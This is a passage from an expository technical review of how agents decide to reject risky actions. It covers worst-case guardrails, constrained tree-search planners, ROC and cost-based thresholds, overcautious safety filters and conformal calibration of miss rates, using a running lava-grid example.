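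The guarantee depends on the prior probability of the true theory. Nobody knows which theory that is, so a designer who wants the guarantee to hold for any theory on the list has to use the smallest prior. With 1,000 equally likely theories, a 95 percent guarantee needs α below 0.00005. The theorem doesn't apply if the true q is 0.30, because that value is not among the three candidates.

The paper gives two other bounds, whose weaknesses show why the list is useful. The first doesn't use the list and is the largest product of posterior and harm for any theory, divided by δ times the prior of the truth. On the grid, the largest product is 0.302 × 0.143 = 0.043. For an 85 percent guarantee, this gives a bound of 0.86. For 98.5 percent, it gives 8.6, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The second bound is the same theory's harm estimate, 0.143. It is valid if the observations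 are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the agent has seen enough of them, but the theorem doesn't specify how many are enough. If q is 0.20, 20 clean exits are too few.

A cautious agent can also allow for uncertainty about what counts as harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail, a separate check on another system's actions, that estimates the probability of violating at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule. For example, the rule "keep away from lava" could mean that the agent must not enter lava, or that it must not even stand next to it. The short path certainly violates the stricter reading, so if that reading is plausible, the guardrail would reject the path even at q = 0.

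### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their rule on a bandit, a task in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms, like the levers of slot machines, and receives a random reward. Their bandit had ten arms, and each episode lasted at most 25 steps, ending early if a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion. Each arm was described by ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward was the number of its features that were on a hidden list. The agent started with all 1,024 possible lists equally likely and learned from each reward. The limit was about the average reward expected from the best arm, so the arms with the highest average rewards were also the most likely to cause an explosion.

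A guardrail blocked every arm whose estimated probability of explosion exceeded a threshold C. If it blocked all ten, the episode ended. The experiment compared four ways of making the estimate over 10,000 episodes:

- A "cheating" guardrail used the true list, which no real agent would have.
- A posterior predictive guardrail averaged over all lists.
- Another took the worst theory admitted at a given α.
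- The last used the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm, although its proof doesn't apply here, because the agent's choices depend on earlier rewards.

Averaging prevented all deaths when C was small. At higher values of C the agent died often, and it generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail. With α close to 1, the α rule rarely blocked anything, and the agent often died. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few deaths and little reward, and raising C didn't help much because the estimates were so far above the true risk. At intermediate values of α, it performed about as well as averaging, sometimes slightly better or worse. The product rule was about as cautious as the α rule with a low α.

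The settings that performed reasonably were mostly ones the theorem does not cover, which is discouraging for the guarantee. Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so there is no guarantee for α above about 0.001. The true theory was always among the candidates, and there were few enough of them to update each one directly, so the overcaution came from the rule itself. However, the test was severe, because reward and danger rose together and a guardrail could hardly block one without the other.

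A further check found that, when α was large, the estimates were usually too low for arms with a true risk of 0.5. Across all arms, the estimates were at or above the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was due to the less dangerous arms, where an overestimate matters least. Tests of a rejection rule should therefore examine the dangerous paths separately.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. Some simple theories fit any amount of data yet predict harm from harmless actions. On the running grid, one such theory is that the top row is solid until the agent's thousandth visit and then collapses. Safe trips before that visit don't lower its posterior relative to the theory that the floor never collapses. If the prior gives it enough weight, the agent will reject both the detour and the short path on the thousandth visit. They suggest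 that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior might limit this overcaution, but they give no bound on how much useful activity the rule would forbid.

### Checking each step or the whole path

Even the cheating guardrail, which used the true risks, had a high death rate at C = 0.1 because it checked one step at a time. If every step has a 0.1 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 25 steps is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93. Keeping the total chance over 25 steps to 0.1 would require a limit of about 0.004 per step.

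Such a strict limit can reject a path whose total risk is within the tolerance, because risk is rarely spread evenly across moves. Dividing a tolerance of 0.2 equally over the six moves of the short path allows about 0.036 per move. At q = 0.05, the agent would reject the path although its total risk is 0.143. Three of the six moves carry no risk, so their share of the allowance is unused. A check on the whole path accepts any q up to about 0.072.

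Applying a worst-case rule one step at a time can also exaggerate the danger. For example, a path might have two exposed cells, with two plausible theories about their slip rates. Under the first theory, the left cell has a slip rate of 0.20 and the right cell is safe, and under the second, the rates are swapped. The path risk is 0.20 under either theory. But if the rule uses the worst theory separately at each cell, it assigns both cells a slip rate of 0.20, which neither theory predicts, and the calculated path risk rises to 0.36.

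Checking the whole path avoids both errors, but the agent must then predict all the way to the end, and prediction errors build up with each step. The agent also relies only on what it knew at the start, unless it checks again along the way.

Recent proposals for guardrails on advanced AI systems face the same problem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the probability of harm too much compared with staying silent. The system estimates this probability from the averaged posterior rather than the worst plausible theory, and uses a strict threshold to allow for errors. The paper sets a separate limit for the whole deployment, because many releases that each pass the check could add up to a larger risk. It suggests a fixed allowance per release or a running budget,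 but leaves open how the individual risks combine. Its safety argument has to assume that the total stays within the limit.

### Discarding branches while planning

A planner can apply the rule to partial paths as well as complete ones, rejecting a dangerous start before it spends time planning the rest. Many planners use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible action sequences through repeated simulation and extends the branches that look most promising. Ordinary MCTS evaluates branches only by reward.

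Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023), in *C-MCTS*, added a safety critic, an ensemble of neural networks that predicts how much cost will follow an action. Cost is a separate count of harm, such as 1 for each unsafe square entered. The critic learns before deployment, in an accurate but slow simulator, where violations hurt nobody. During deployment the agent plans with a faster and cruder simulator. Each time the search is about to extend a branch, it goes through these steps:

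1. The critic gives a mean prediction and a standard deviation for every available action.
2. The planner ignores any prediction whose standard deviation exceeds a limit, σ_max.
3. For the remaining actions, it adds the cost already incurred on the branch to the predicted cost.
4. If the sum exceeds the allowed cost, it prunes the action. It keeps all the others.

In the last step, "all the others" includes the actions whose predictions were ignored, so the planner keeps a branch when the networks disagree strongly. A mean-plus-margin rule would reject it. For example, the five models from the previous section have a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.14. With σ_max = 0.1, C-MCTS would ignore their predictions and keep the path, even if their mean were 0.9.

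Lowering σ_max, the tolerance for uncertainty, made the agent less safe in a test on Rocksample, a grid task in which a rover collects rocks and may make only a limited number of measurements. With σ_max = 0.1, the planner ignored most of the critic's predictions, and the agent exceeded its allowed cost. With σ_max = 0.5, the agent stayed within the limit and had far fewer violations.

The test closest to the running example is the paper's Safe Gridworld, an 8 × 8 map. The agent starts in the bottom left region and has to reach the top right corner without entering any unsafe square. It can go around the unsafe region by the top or by the right. In the eight squares at the top, wind pushes the agent down one square with probability 0.3, whatever action it takes. The simulator used for planning had no wind, and the one used to train the critic had wind with probability 0.25. The allowed cost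 was 0.

Parthasarathy and colleagues compared C-MCTS with CC-MCP, an earlier planner that estimates costs with the planning simulator alone. Over 100 episodes, CC-MCP used both routes, which would have been right without wind, and entered unsafe squares. C-MCTS kept to the two rightmost columns and had no violations. It needed 512 planning iterations per decision, compared with about a million for CC-MCP.

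The experiment shows that a good critic can make up for a bad planning model, but it provides much less evidence about an agent that doesn't know the wind. The critic's figure for the wind was off by only 0.05, and the exact figure hardly mattered because, with an allowed cost of 0, any real chance of drifting onto an unsafe square was too much. C-MCTS was less robust when the critic itself learned from an inaccurate simulator. In Rocksample, training with an overstated sensor accuracy led to violations when the error reached 32.5 percent, and the agent was safer when the error was at most 11.7 percent.

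C-MCTS can also let the agent take a path whose total risk exceeds the limit, as the running grid shows. Suppose lava has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, so a branch on which the agent has survived a risky move still has an accumulated cost of 0. Let q be 0.05 and the allowed cost 0.1, and suppose the critic predicts the undiscounted risk of each move followed by the safest continuation. A move right from one cell above the lava to another has a predicted cost of 0.0975, because the agent must get away from two such cells. Each of these moves is within the limit, so C-MCTS would let the agent follow the whole short path, which has a risk of 0.143.

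### Planners after C-MCTS

*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) lists C-MCTS alongside two later planners that encode and enforce the limit differently. One, T-UCT, deals with the forgotten risk. Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024) point out in *Threshold UCT* that a fifty-fifty gamble on a loss uses up budget equal to half that loss, even if the agent wins. Their planner updates the remaining budget after each move so that, on average over the possible outcomes, the loss incurred plus the new budget never exceeds the old budget. This holds for the planner's estimates, and the true probabilities may differ. On the running grid, an agent that starts with a budget of 0.1 and survives one exit at q = 0.05 has about 0.053 left. Another move along the lava would need 0.0975, so the agent has to climb to the top row.

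T-UCT limits the average cost, which is a weaker requirement than rejecting every path above the limit. The planner may choose at random between a risky action and a safe one, in proportions that bring the average up to the limit. On the walled grid, with q = 0.05 and a limit of 0.1, it could send the agent down the short path, which has a risk of 0.143, on 70 percent of trips and have it stop on the rest. The average risk would be 0.1, even though the agent would take a path above the limit on most trips.

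Kurečka and colleagues tested T-UCT on grids of 6 × 6 and 25 × 25 squares, where the agent collects gold, may slide sideways, and can die in traps. They also used a model of Manhattan traffic in which the agent accepts or refuses maintenance jobs. They compared T-UCT with two older planners, RAMCP and CC-POMCP. RAMCP collected high rewards but met the cost limit in at most half of the large-grid cases that allowed some cost, whereas T-UCT met it in 80 to 100 percent. CC-POMCP was often as safe as T-UCT or safer, but in Manhattan it refused nearly all the jobs and collected up to ten times less reward. It was overcautious because it settled too slowly on the right trade-off between reward and cost.

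Pruning also disturbs the search, because MCTS uses visit counts to choose which branch to explore next, and visits to a deleted branch remain in the counts of the states above it. The planner in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) corrects those counts whenever it removes an action that fails a probability-of-safety test.

The other later planner on the list, from Zhang and colleagues, limits the average harm over the worst trips, for instance the worst 10 percent. Economists call this measure conditional value at risk. For a single all-or-nothing hazard, limiting it is equivalent to limiting the path risk. If entering lava counts as a harm of 1, the average over the worst tenth of trips is ten times the path risk, up to a maximum of 1, so a limit of 0.5 on that average is the same as a 5 percent limit on path risk. The measure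 is more useful when some accidents are worse than others.

Their best version, W-MCTS, adds the margin that shrinks with visits. On a grid with hazard cells that cost 1 each, it brought the average cost of the worst tenth below the limit within 2,000 episodes, which ordinary MCTS never did. But the limit was five hazard cells per 25-step trip, which is lenient and would be unsuitable for lava. In a highway simulation, W-MCTS had an average cost of 0.148, against 0.448 for a baseline labeled C-MCTS, and it earned more reward. It's unclear whether this baseline is the planner of Parthasarathy and colleagues, because the paper describes a safety critic but cites the older CC-POMCP, which has none.

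## How many safe paths are lost in catching the unsafe ones?

A fair test of a rejection rule has to count the safe paths it forbids as well as the accidents, because an agent can avoid all lava by never leaving the start cell. In the Manhattan traffic tests, counting only accidents would not have shown how many jobs CC-POMCP refused.

### Two error rates

A rule can be right or wrong in two ways:

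| | Unsafe path | Safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Rule rejects | caught hazard | false rejection |
| Rule accepts | missed hazard | correct acceptance |

The miss rate is the share of unsafe paths that the rule accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of safe paths that it rejects. "Unsafe" refers to a path's risk, not its outcome, so an agent can follow an unsafe path without ending up in lava.

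Suppose the tolerance is 0.2 and the running grid has one of two floors. On one, q is 0.02 and the short path has a risk of 0.059, so it is safe. On the other, q is 0.10 and the risk is 0.271, so the path is unsafe. The agent has a record of exits from the cells above the lava, and it rejects the short path if the record contains too many slips.

| Exits on record | Reject at | Miss rate | False rejection rate |
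|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 slip or more | 12.2% | 33.2% |
| 20 | 2 or more | 39.2% | 6.0% |
| 20 | 3 or more | 67.7% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 5 or more | 2.4% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 7 or more | 11.7% | 0.4% |

With 20 exits, any change to the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. More data can lower both. The last rule in the table has fewer errors of each kind than any of the 20-exit rules.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is the usual way to show this trade-off. It plots the hit rate, which is 1 minus the miss rate, against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold (Flach, 2016, *ROC Analysis*). The curve runs from a rule that rejects nothing to a rule that rejects everything. Changing the threshold moves the agent along the curve, and better predictions raise the curve.

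The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe path gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one. With ties counted as half, it is 0.86 for slip counts from 20 exits and 0.99 for counts from 100. The area can mislead because it covers thresholds that nobody would use. If a detector scores half of the unsafe paths above every safe path and the other half below every safe path, its area is 0.5, the same as guessing. But with a high threshold, it would catch half of the unsafe paths without rejecting any safe ones.

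### Deriving the threshold from costs

The curve lists the available compromises, and costs can pick one. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general principle: choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. On the walled grid, success on the short path is worth 44 and stopping is worth 0. Let L be the total loss on a trip that ends in lava, and R the path risk. The agent should accept if

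(1 − R) × 44 − R × L ≥ 0, so R ≤ 44/(44 + L).

On the open grid, the agent gives up the detour's 42 points if it takes the short path, so the right-hand side of the first inequality is 42 and the limit becomes 2/(44 + L).

| Loss in lava | Limit on the walled grid | Limit on the open grid |
|---|---|---|
| L = 50 | 0.47 | 0.021 |
| L = 1,000 | 0.042 | 0.0019 |

(With the standard rewards, the exact limit on the walled grid is the 45 percent given earlier, because the moves before a slip also cost points.)

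The hazard is the same on both grids, but rejecting the path loses the agent 44 points on one and 2 on the other, so the risk limits differ by a factor of 22. How much risk an agent should accept therefore depends on what else it could do.

The limit also determines how precisely the agent needs to know the risk. After 20 clean exits, the highest of the four risk estimates in the previous section was 0.362. On the walled grid with L = 50, the limit is 0.47, so all four estimates fall below it and the choice of rule makes no difference. On the open grid, only the point estimate is below the limit. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes the same point about classifiers. If a probability above 0.8 is enough for an answer, it doesn't matter whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

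These limits are a case of Chow's rule (*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, 1970), under which a classifier should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. Compared with a successful trip, lava loses 44 + L points and a rejection loses 44, or 2 if there is a detour, so the agent should reject when R × (44 + L) exceeds the loss from rejecting. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with an abstention loss that varies from case to case, which an agent needs if only some of its maps have a detour.

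Many designers can't assign a number to the harm of entering lava. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, compare Chow's approach with two that don't need such a number. One accepts as many cases as possible while keeping their average risk below a target. The other minimizes the average risk of accepted cases while accepting at least a fixed share of all cases. Franc and colleagues proved that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts cases below some risk threshold, rejects those above it, and possibly chooses at random for cases exactly on it. The target on average risk has the weakness already seen in T-UCT, since very safe paths can lower the average enough for a path above the target to be accepted.

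These approaches all depend on good risk estimates. Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says are impossible to get in practice. The other two need only a correct ranking from least to most risky, provided the right threshold can be found on test data. They might therefore still work with an ensemble like the one Singh tested, which was better at ranking its errors than at estimating their size.

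Unfamiliar maps are a separate problem, because even the ranking of paths may be wrong on them. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes rejection for ambiguity from rejection for novelty.

### A strict rule and a lax rule

Suppose an agent has to judge 100 paths, 20 unsafe and 80 safe, and its designers can choose between two rules.

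| | Unsafe paths rejected | Safe paths rejected | Miss rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 19 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 5% | 40% |
| Lax rule | 14 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 30% | 5% |

The strict rule catches 5 more hazards but also rejects 28 more safe paths. It is better only if a missed hazard is more than 28/5 = 5.6 times as bad as a false rejection.

To illustrate that ratio, suppose every path is the short path on a walled grid, with q = 0.10 on the unsafe floors and 0.02 on the safe ones. Under the lax rule, the agent sets out 82 times and can expect about 76 successes and 6 accidents. Under the strict rule, it sets out 49 times and can expect about 46 successes and 3 accidents. Switching from the lax rule to the strict one therefore loses about 30 successful trips and prevents about 3 accidents, which is worthwhile if L is above about 440.

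Most of the accidents under either rule happen on safe paths because the agent takes so many of them. Under the lax rule, the 6 missed hazards account for fewer than 2 of the 6 expected accidents. Only a lower tolerance, not a lower miss rate, would prevent the others.

Designers who are unsure how harmful each kind of error is can still discard some rules. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett draw the convex hull, a line around the outside of the ROC points. A rule below this line is never the best choice, however harmful each kind of error is and however common the hazards are.

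### When unsafe paths are rare

In that comparison, one path in five was unsafe. Suppose instead that one in 1,000 is unsafe, and that the detector has a hit rate of 95 percent and a false rejection rate of 5 percent. Of 100,000 paths, 100 are unsafe, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also rejects 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones, so about 98 percent of the paths it rejects are safe.

The ROC curve doesn't show this, because each axis describes only one kind of path. On the 100 paths from the previous example, the same detector would reject 19 unsafe paths and 4 safe ones, so only 17 percent of its rejections would be wrong. Adding extra hazards to a test set makes the miss rate easier to measure, but it also makes the rejections look far more trustworthy than they will be in use.

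The same problem is well known in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson argues that the false alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness because attacks are so rare. For half of the rejections in the path example to be right, the false rejection rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent.

A detector that is usually wrong when it rejects a path can still be worth using, but only where the agent has an alternative that loses few points. Let L be 1,000, let q be 0.10 on the unsafe floors, and suppose the agent never slips on the safe floors. On the open grid, the 4,995 unnecessary detours lose 2 points each, about 10,000 in total, while the 95 caught hazards save about 27,000. On the walled grid, the false rejections lose 44 points each, about 220,000 in total, while the caught hazards save only about 23,000.

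This calculation assumes that everyone keeps acting on the detector's rejections. If every rejection sends a request to a human supervisor, 98 percent of those requests will be false alarms. The University of Texas at Austin lecture notes *Intrusion Detection* warn that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore such a system.

### Overcaution from missing information

Some false rejections happen because the detector lacks the information to tell safe paths from unsafe ones. If the agent's internal description of the example grid recorded only the agent's column, the top and middle rows would look the same. The agent then couldn't block moves above the lava without also blocking the detour.

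Mootz, Amani and Akhavian measured this effect in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026). In their simulation, a planner uses a compressed description of camera images to steer a ball through a U-shaped maze with a block at a random position. A filter checks each action and brakes the ball if it predicts that the action would lead to a collision.

The planner's description no longer included the block, even though the block was visible in the camera image. Mootz and colleagues therefore compared a filter that used this description with one that learned its own description only from examples of safe and unsafe actions. They set the thresholds so that both filters would accept about the same share of hazards.

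| Target miss rate | Safe actions refused, planner's description | Safe actions refused, separate description |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 28.0% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.4% |

The separate description more than halved the refusals at the strictest setting but made no real difference at the laxest.

When a filter refuses single actions, the refusals add up over a trip. At a miss rate of 2 percent, the filter with the planner's description let the ball reach only 39 percent of the reachable goals and stalled it until time ran out in all the other cases. With the separate description, the ball reached 72 percent, the same as with no filter, and collisions ended 7 percent of episodes instead of 48 percent.

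The filter with the planner's description accepted only 1.8 percent of all hazards, but it accepted 15 percent of those caused by the block. It met its target mainly by recognizing the walls. These results come from one maze and one planner, but Mootz and colleagues proved that the underlying limit is general. If a filter makes one decision for each group of similar situations and must reject every recorded hazard, it must also reject every safe action in the same group as one.

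### Safety critics that judge nearly everything unsafe

Overcaution can also come from training. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) studied safety critics, the cost predictors that C-MCTS also uses. Costs are often rare and noisy, so an ordinary critic can underestimate them. A conservative critic counters this with a training term that raises its predictions, but the term also raises the predicted costs of harmless actions that the agent has seldom tried.

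The damage comes from how the agent uses these predictions. It learns by maximizing

predicted reward − λ × predicted cost,

and it improves its policy by following the slope of this quantity, meaning how much it would change if the action changed slightly. If the critic assigns a high cost almost everywhere, the slope no longer leads away from real hazards. In areas that are already safe, the inflated cost can also drown out the reward. After an episode that exceeds the cost budget, the algorithm raises λ. According to Bethell and colleagues, the critic can saturate when λ is high and mark nearly every action as unsafe, which leaves the agent with nothing to learn from.

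Their Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) adds caution mainly where the critic is unsure. For each recorded state and action, it computes a score

u = gᵀ(Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + δI)⁻¹g.

Here g lists how strongly the prediction depends on each of the critic's parameters, the sum is over the examples in the current training batch, and δI is a small term that keeps the calculation stable. The score u is high when the prediction depends on parameters that the batch barely constrains. If the critic stored one number for each cell-action pair, u would be about 1/n, where n is the number of times the pair occurs in the batch.

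The weight on the cautious term is log(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above the batch average. In the one-number-per-cell case, an action seen once would get a weight of 0.69, and one seen 20 times would get 0.05. (The formula in the conference version by Bethell and colleagues seems to have the wrong sign. Minimizing it as printed would lower the predicted cost of untried actions, although the text describes the opposite.)

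A second step tries to reduce the uncertainty. The program picks the most uncertain examples and moves their predicted costs toward a weighted average of the costs of similar examples that the critic is confident about, with a penalty to discourage large changes. This makes sense if danger varies smoothly, but on a lava grid it could give an unexplored lava cell the low cost of the floor beside it.

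Bethell and colleagues trained every method five times on each of six simulated tasks. In four tasks, a car had to reach a goal or press the right button while avoiding hazards. In another, a robot arm had to reach a point, and in the last, a running robot had to stay within a speed limit. They report about 40 percent fewer safety violations and an 83 percent smaller error in the slope of the predicted cost.

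The 40 percent figure compares USC's average training cost on the easier button task, 6.02, with the 9.50 of an agent that had no safety mechanism. The conservative critic had a lower cost than either, 5.57, but earned less reward. The 83 percent figure compares USC's slope error on one of the goal tasks, 0.10, with the ordinary critic's 0.58. The conservative critic's error was 1.95, which supports the claim that its predictions misrepresent where the danger lies.

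After training, each method had ten trial runs per task. The button tasks separated them most clearly. Both had a cost budget of 5.

| Method | Easier task: success | Easier task: cost | Harder task: success | Harder task: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 90% | 71.4 | 100% | 31.3 |
| Ordinary critic | 50% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Conservative critic | 70% | 7.9 | 80% | 14.1 |
| USC | 100% | 15.9 | 100% | 13.6 |

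USC was the only one of the three critics to finish every run, but it exceeded the budget about threefold on both tasks. Overall, it exceeded the budget on four of the six tasks. The ordinary critic's perfect safety record on the harder task has no value, because the critic never pressed the button. On the easier task, though, it succeeded half the time with zero safety cost, and someone who cares enough about the hazards would prefer that to USC. The averages are also rough, with a standard deviation of 28.4 for USC's cost on the easier task.

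The table also doesn't fit very well with the claim that excessive conservatism is the main cause of failure. If it were, the conservative critic should have been the most cautious, but the ordinary critic was. USC does seem to strike a better balance than its rivals on these tasks, but the evidence that it does so by reducing overcaution is weaker.

### Harms that are not for sale

Any threshold derived from costs allows some chance of disaster if the reward is high enough. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that some failures are categorically unacceptable and should have zero probability. It points out that a budget for average cost still permits a rare catastrophe on an individual trip, and argues that engineers, auditors and the public need to know the conditions under which a system will never fail. Requiring zero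 probability amounts to making L infinite in the formulas above, which reduces both limits to 0.

Blocking unsafe actions need not make the agent less capable. Oh and colleagues consider a perfect filter, which blocks an action only if it could take the agent out of the largest set of states where it can stay safe forever. They proved that an agent trained with such a filter can eventually do as well as the best policy that never fails. In tests with a simulated car, a filter that checked whether the car could still stop safely after each proposed action allowed no violations, and the car earned at least as much reward as without a filter. A second filter, which relied on a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations.

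However, the theorem compares the agent only with policies that never fail. If q is above 0, a perfect filter on the open grid keeps the agent off the cells above the lava, and the agent takes the detour for 42 points. On the walled grid, every route to the goal crosses those cells, so the filter confines the agent to the start and the cell above it. With q = 0.01, the short path has a 3 percent risk and an average return of 41, but the filtered agent can do no better than stop and receive 0. The theorem still holds because 0 is the best return available to any policy that never fails.

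Learning makes the difficulty worse because no amount of data can show that a risk is exactly zero. Even after 1,000 clean exits, the 95 percent upper bound on q is 0.3 percent. If the agent applies the same doubt to every floor cell, a rule that allows no risk will forbid the detour too. The theorem avoids this by assuming that a perfect filter exists and that some states let the agent stay safe forever. Designers can approximate this by assuming bounds on how far the environment may deviate from the model, then forbidding anything that could fail within those bounds. The probability of failure is then zero only if the bounds are correct, so someone still has to decide how much risk of wrong bounds to accept.

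## Can the rejection threshold be set so that its error rate is guaranteed?

Designers who will accept missing at most 10 percent of unsafe paths need a threshold that achieves this. The error rates in the previous section's tables could be calculated because the slip rates on the safe and unsafe floors were known. Real designers rarely know these rates. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the threshold from examples, and its guarantee holds even if the agent's risk estimates are poor.

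### A threshold from 19 unsafe paths

Suppose the agent has to cross many copies of the example grid, each with its own slip rate. The designers have tested some copies thoroughly and found 19 on which the short path is unsafe, meaning its risk is above 0.2. These 19 paths are the calibration set, and the agent must not have learned its risk estimates from them.

The agent gives each path a risk score, which can be any number meant to be higher for more dangerous paths. It could be an ensemble's mean estimate, for example, or the disagreement between the ensemble's members. Sorted from the lowest, the 19 scores begin

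0.06, 0.11, 0.13, 0.17, 0.18, 0.24, …

The designers set the threshold at the second-lowest score, 0.11, and the agent rejects every path that scores 0.11 or more.

Now the agent comes to a new floor, where the short path is also unsafe. If this path comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 paths are ranked from lowest score to highest. The agent accepts it only if it scores below 0.11, which puts it in first or second place. The chance that the agent accepts this unsafe path is therefore 2/20, or 10 percent. Ties can only lower this figure, because the agent rejects a path that scores exactly 0.11.

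The argument assumes only that every order of the 20 paths is equally likely, a property called exchangeability. Paths drawn independently from the same source satisfy it. For N unsafe examples and a target miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is α(N + 1) rounded down.

With eight examples and a target of 10 percent, k is 0. Even the lowest of the eight scores would be too high a threshold, because a new unsafe path has a 1/9 (11 percent) chance of scoring below it. The agent can meet the target only by rejecting every path. With nine examples the chance is exactly 1/10, so nine is the minimum. In general, the target can't be lower than 1/(N + 1) for N examples, as Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) state in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*.

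In this example, five of the 19 unsafe paths score below 0.2. An agent that took its scores at face value would have accepted all five, a miss rate of 26 percent. Calibration makes up for such underestimates by lowering the threshold. It would still limit the miss rate if the scores were random numbers, but then the agent would reject about 90 percent of the safe paths too, and an accepted path would be as likely to be unsafe as any other.

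### Missed hazards and false alarms

Calibrating the threshold on unsafe paths limits missed hazards. Applying the same ranking argument to safe or familiar paths limits false alarms instead. The two guarantees are easy to confuse because both come from "conformal calibration" of a safety filter, but neither limits the other kind of error.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, calibrated the rejection threshold on failures. Their robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and the arm failed if more than five grains spilled. Before each short sequence of movements, a learned model predicted the probability of a spill. One version of the model used only a camera, which couldn't show whether the bottle was full. The other also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger.

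The camera-only model was far too optimistic, predicting less than a 20 percent chance of a spill for more than half of the sequences that caused one. Kim and colleagues recorded 50 spills and aimed for a miss rate of 12 percent, so the threshold was the sixth-lowest of the 50 predictions. They then tested each version on 50 full and 50 empty bottles.

| Model | Threshold | Full bottles spilled | Empty bottles poured |
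|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.02 | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 0.24 | 14% | 60% |

Seven spills in 50 trials are consistent with the 12 percent target. Both versions therefore roughly met the target on full bottles, but the camera-only version stopped 82 percent of the harmless pours, while the other stopped only 40 percent.

On the example grid, an agent that scored the short path from the picture alone would give it the same score on every floor. That score would become the threshold, and the agent would reject the short path on every floor.

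*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) calibrates the threshold on familiar data instead. Its filter, UNISafe, overrides actions that could lead to a known kind of failure or to a situation the model can't predict reliably. It measures reliability by how much an ensemble of models disagrees, using a formula meant to exclude random noise.

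In one task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. For each of 100 held-out trajectories, Seo and colleagues found the level of disagreement that 5 percent of its steps exceeded. They set the threshold at the 96th-lowest of these levels. This gives at least a 95 percent chance that no more than 5 percent of the steps in a new trajectory from the same source will raise an alarm. They tested the filters from 1,000 starting positions.

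| Filter | Failed | Ran out of time | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 1% | 68% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| UNISafe, with noise included in the score | 18% | 28% | 54% |

UNISafe helped, but its 20 percent failure rate could not have been predicted from the 5 percent settings. The calibration data contained no examples labeled as unfamiliar dangers, so calibration could not establish how many the filter would miss.

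The gap is clearer in a test with a simulated car whose training data included no failures. With the calibrated threshold, the filter correctly classified 93 percent of safe states and 95 percent of unsafe ones. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, it correctly classified 98 percent of safe states but only 43 percent of unsafe ones. The false-alarm guarantee would still hold at the higher threshold, because raising the threshold cannot add alarms.

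Both kinds of guarantee cover only one component, so the rest of the system can still fail. Kim and colleagues also had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A camera-only filter tended to intervene early enough, but its learned fallback behavior left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user show the robot a picture of what to avoid, and calibrates how similar a situation must be to that picture to count as a failure. This limits missed failures, and users can change the threshold without retraining. However, the filter applies the threshold to a learned prediction of future similarity, and the guarantee doesn't cover errors in that prediction.

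### Learning unsafe regions from human stops

People can sometimes recognize unsafe behavior that nobody can define. Feldman and colleagues show a person recorded or simulated drone flights, and the person stops each flight when it starts to look unsafe. The drone's state at that moment, including its position, angle and speed, becomes an example of an unsafe state.

The risk score is the distance from the drone's current state to the nearest unsafe example, so here a low score means danger. To set the alarm distance, Feldman and colleagues measure the distance from each unsafe example to the nearest other one. With 19 examples and a target miss rate of 10 percent, they would take the 18th-shortest of the 19 distances. The drone raises an alarm whenever it comes within that distance of any unsafe example.

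Most conformal methods need separate data for learning the score and for calibrating it, but this one uses the same examples for both. A strictly fair ranking would count the new state as a possible neighbor of each old example. Leaving it out can only lengthen the measured distances and therefore the alarm distance, which makes the drone more cautious.

The guarantee also covers whole flights, even though the drone checks its state many times. An unsafe flight with no alarm at all has none at its last recorded state, which happens on at most 10 percent of unsafe flights. In one simulation, a drone with no information about the obstacles in a room crashed on 52 percent of its flights. With a 10 percent miss rate, at most 5.2 percent of all flights would crash without an alarm.

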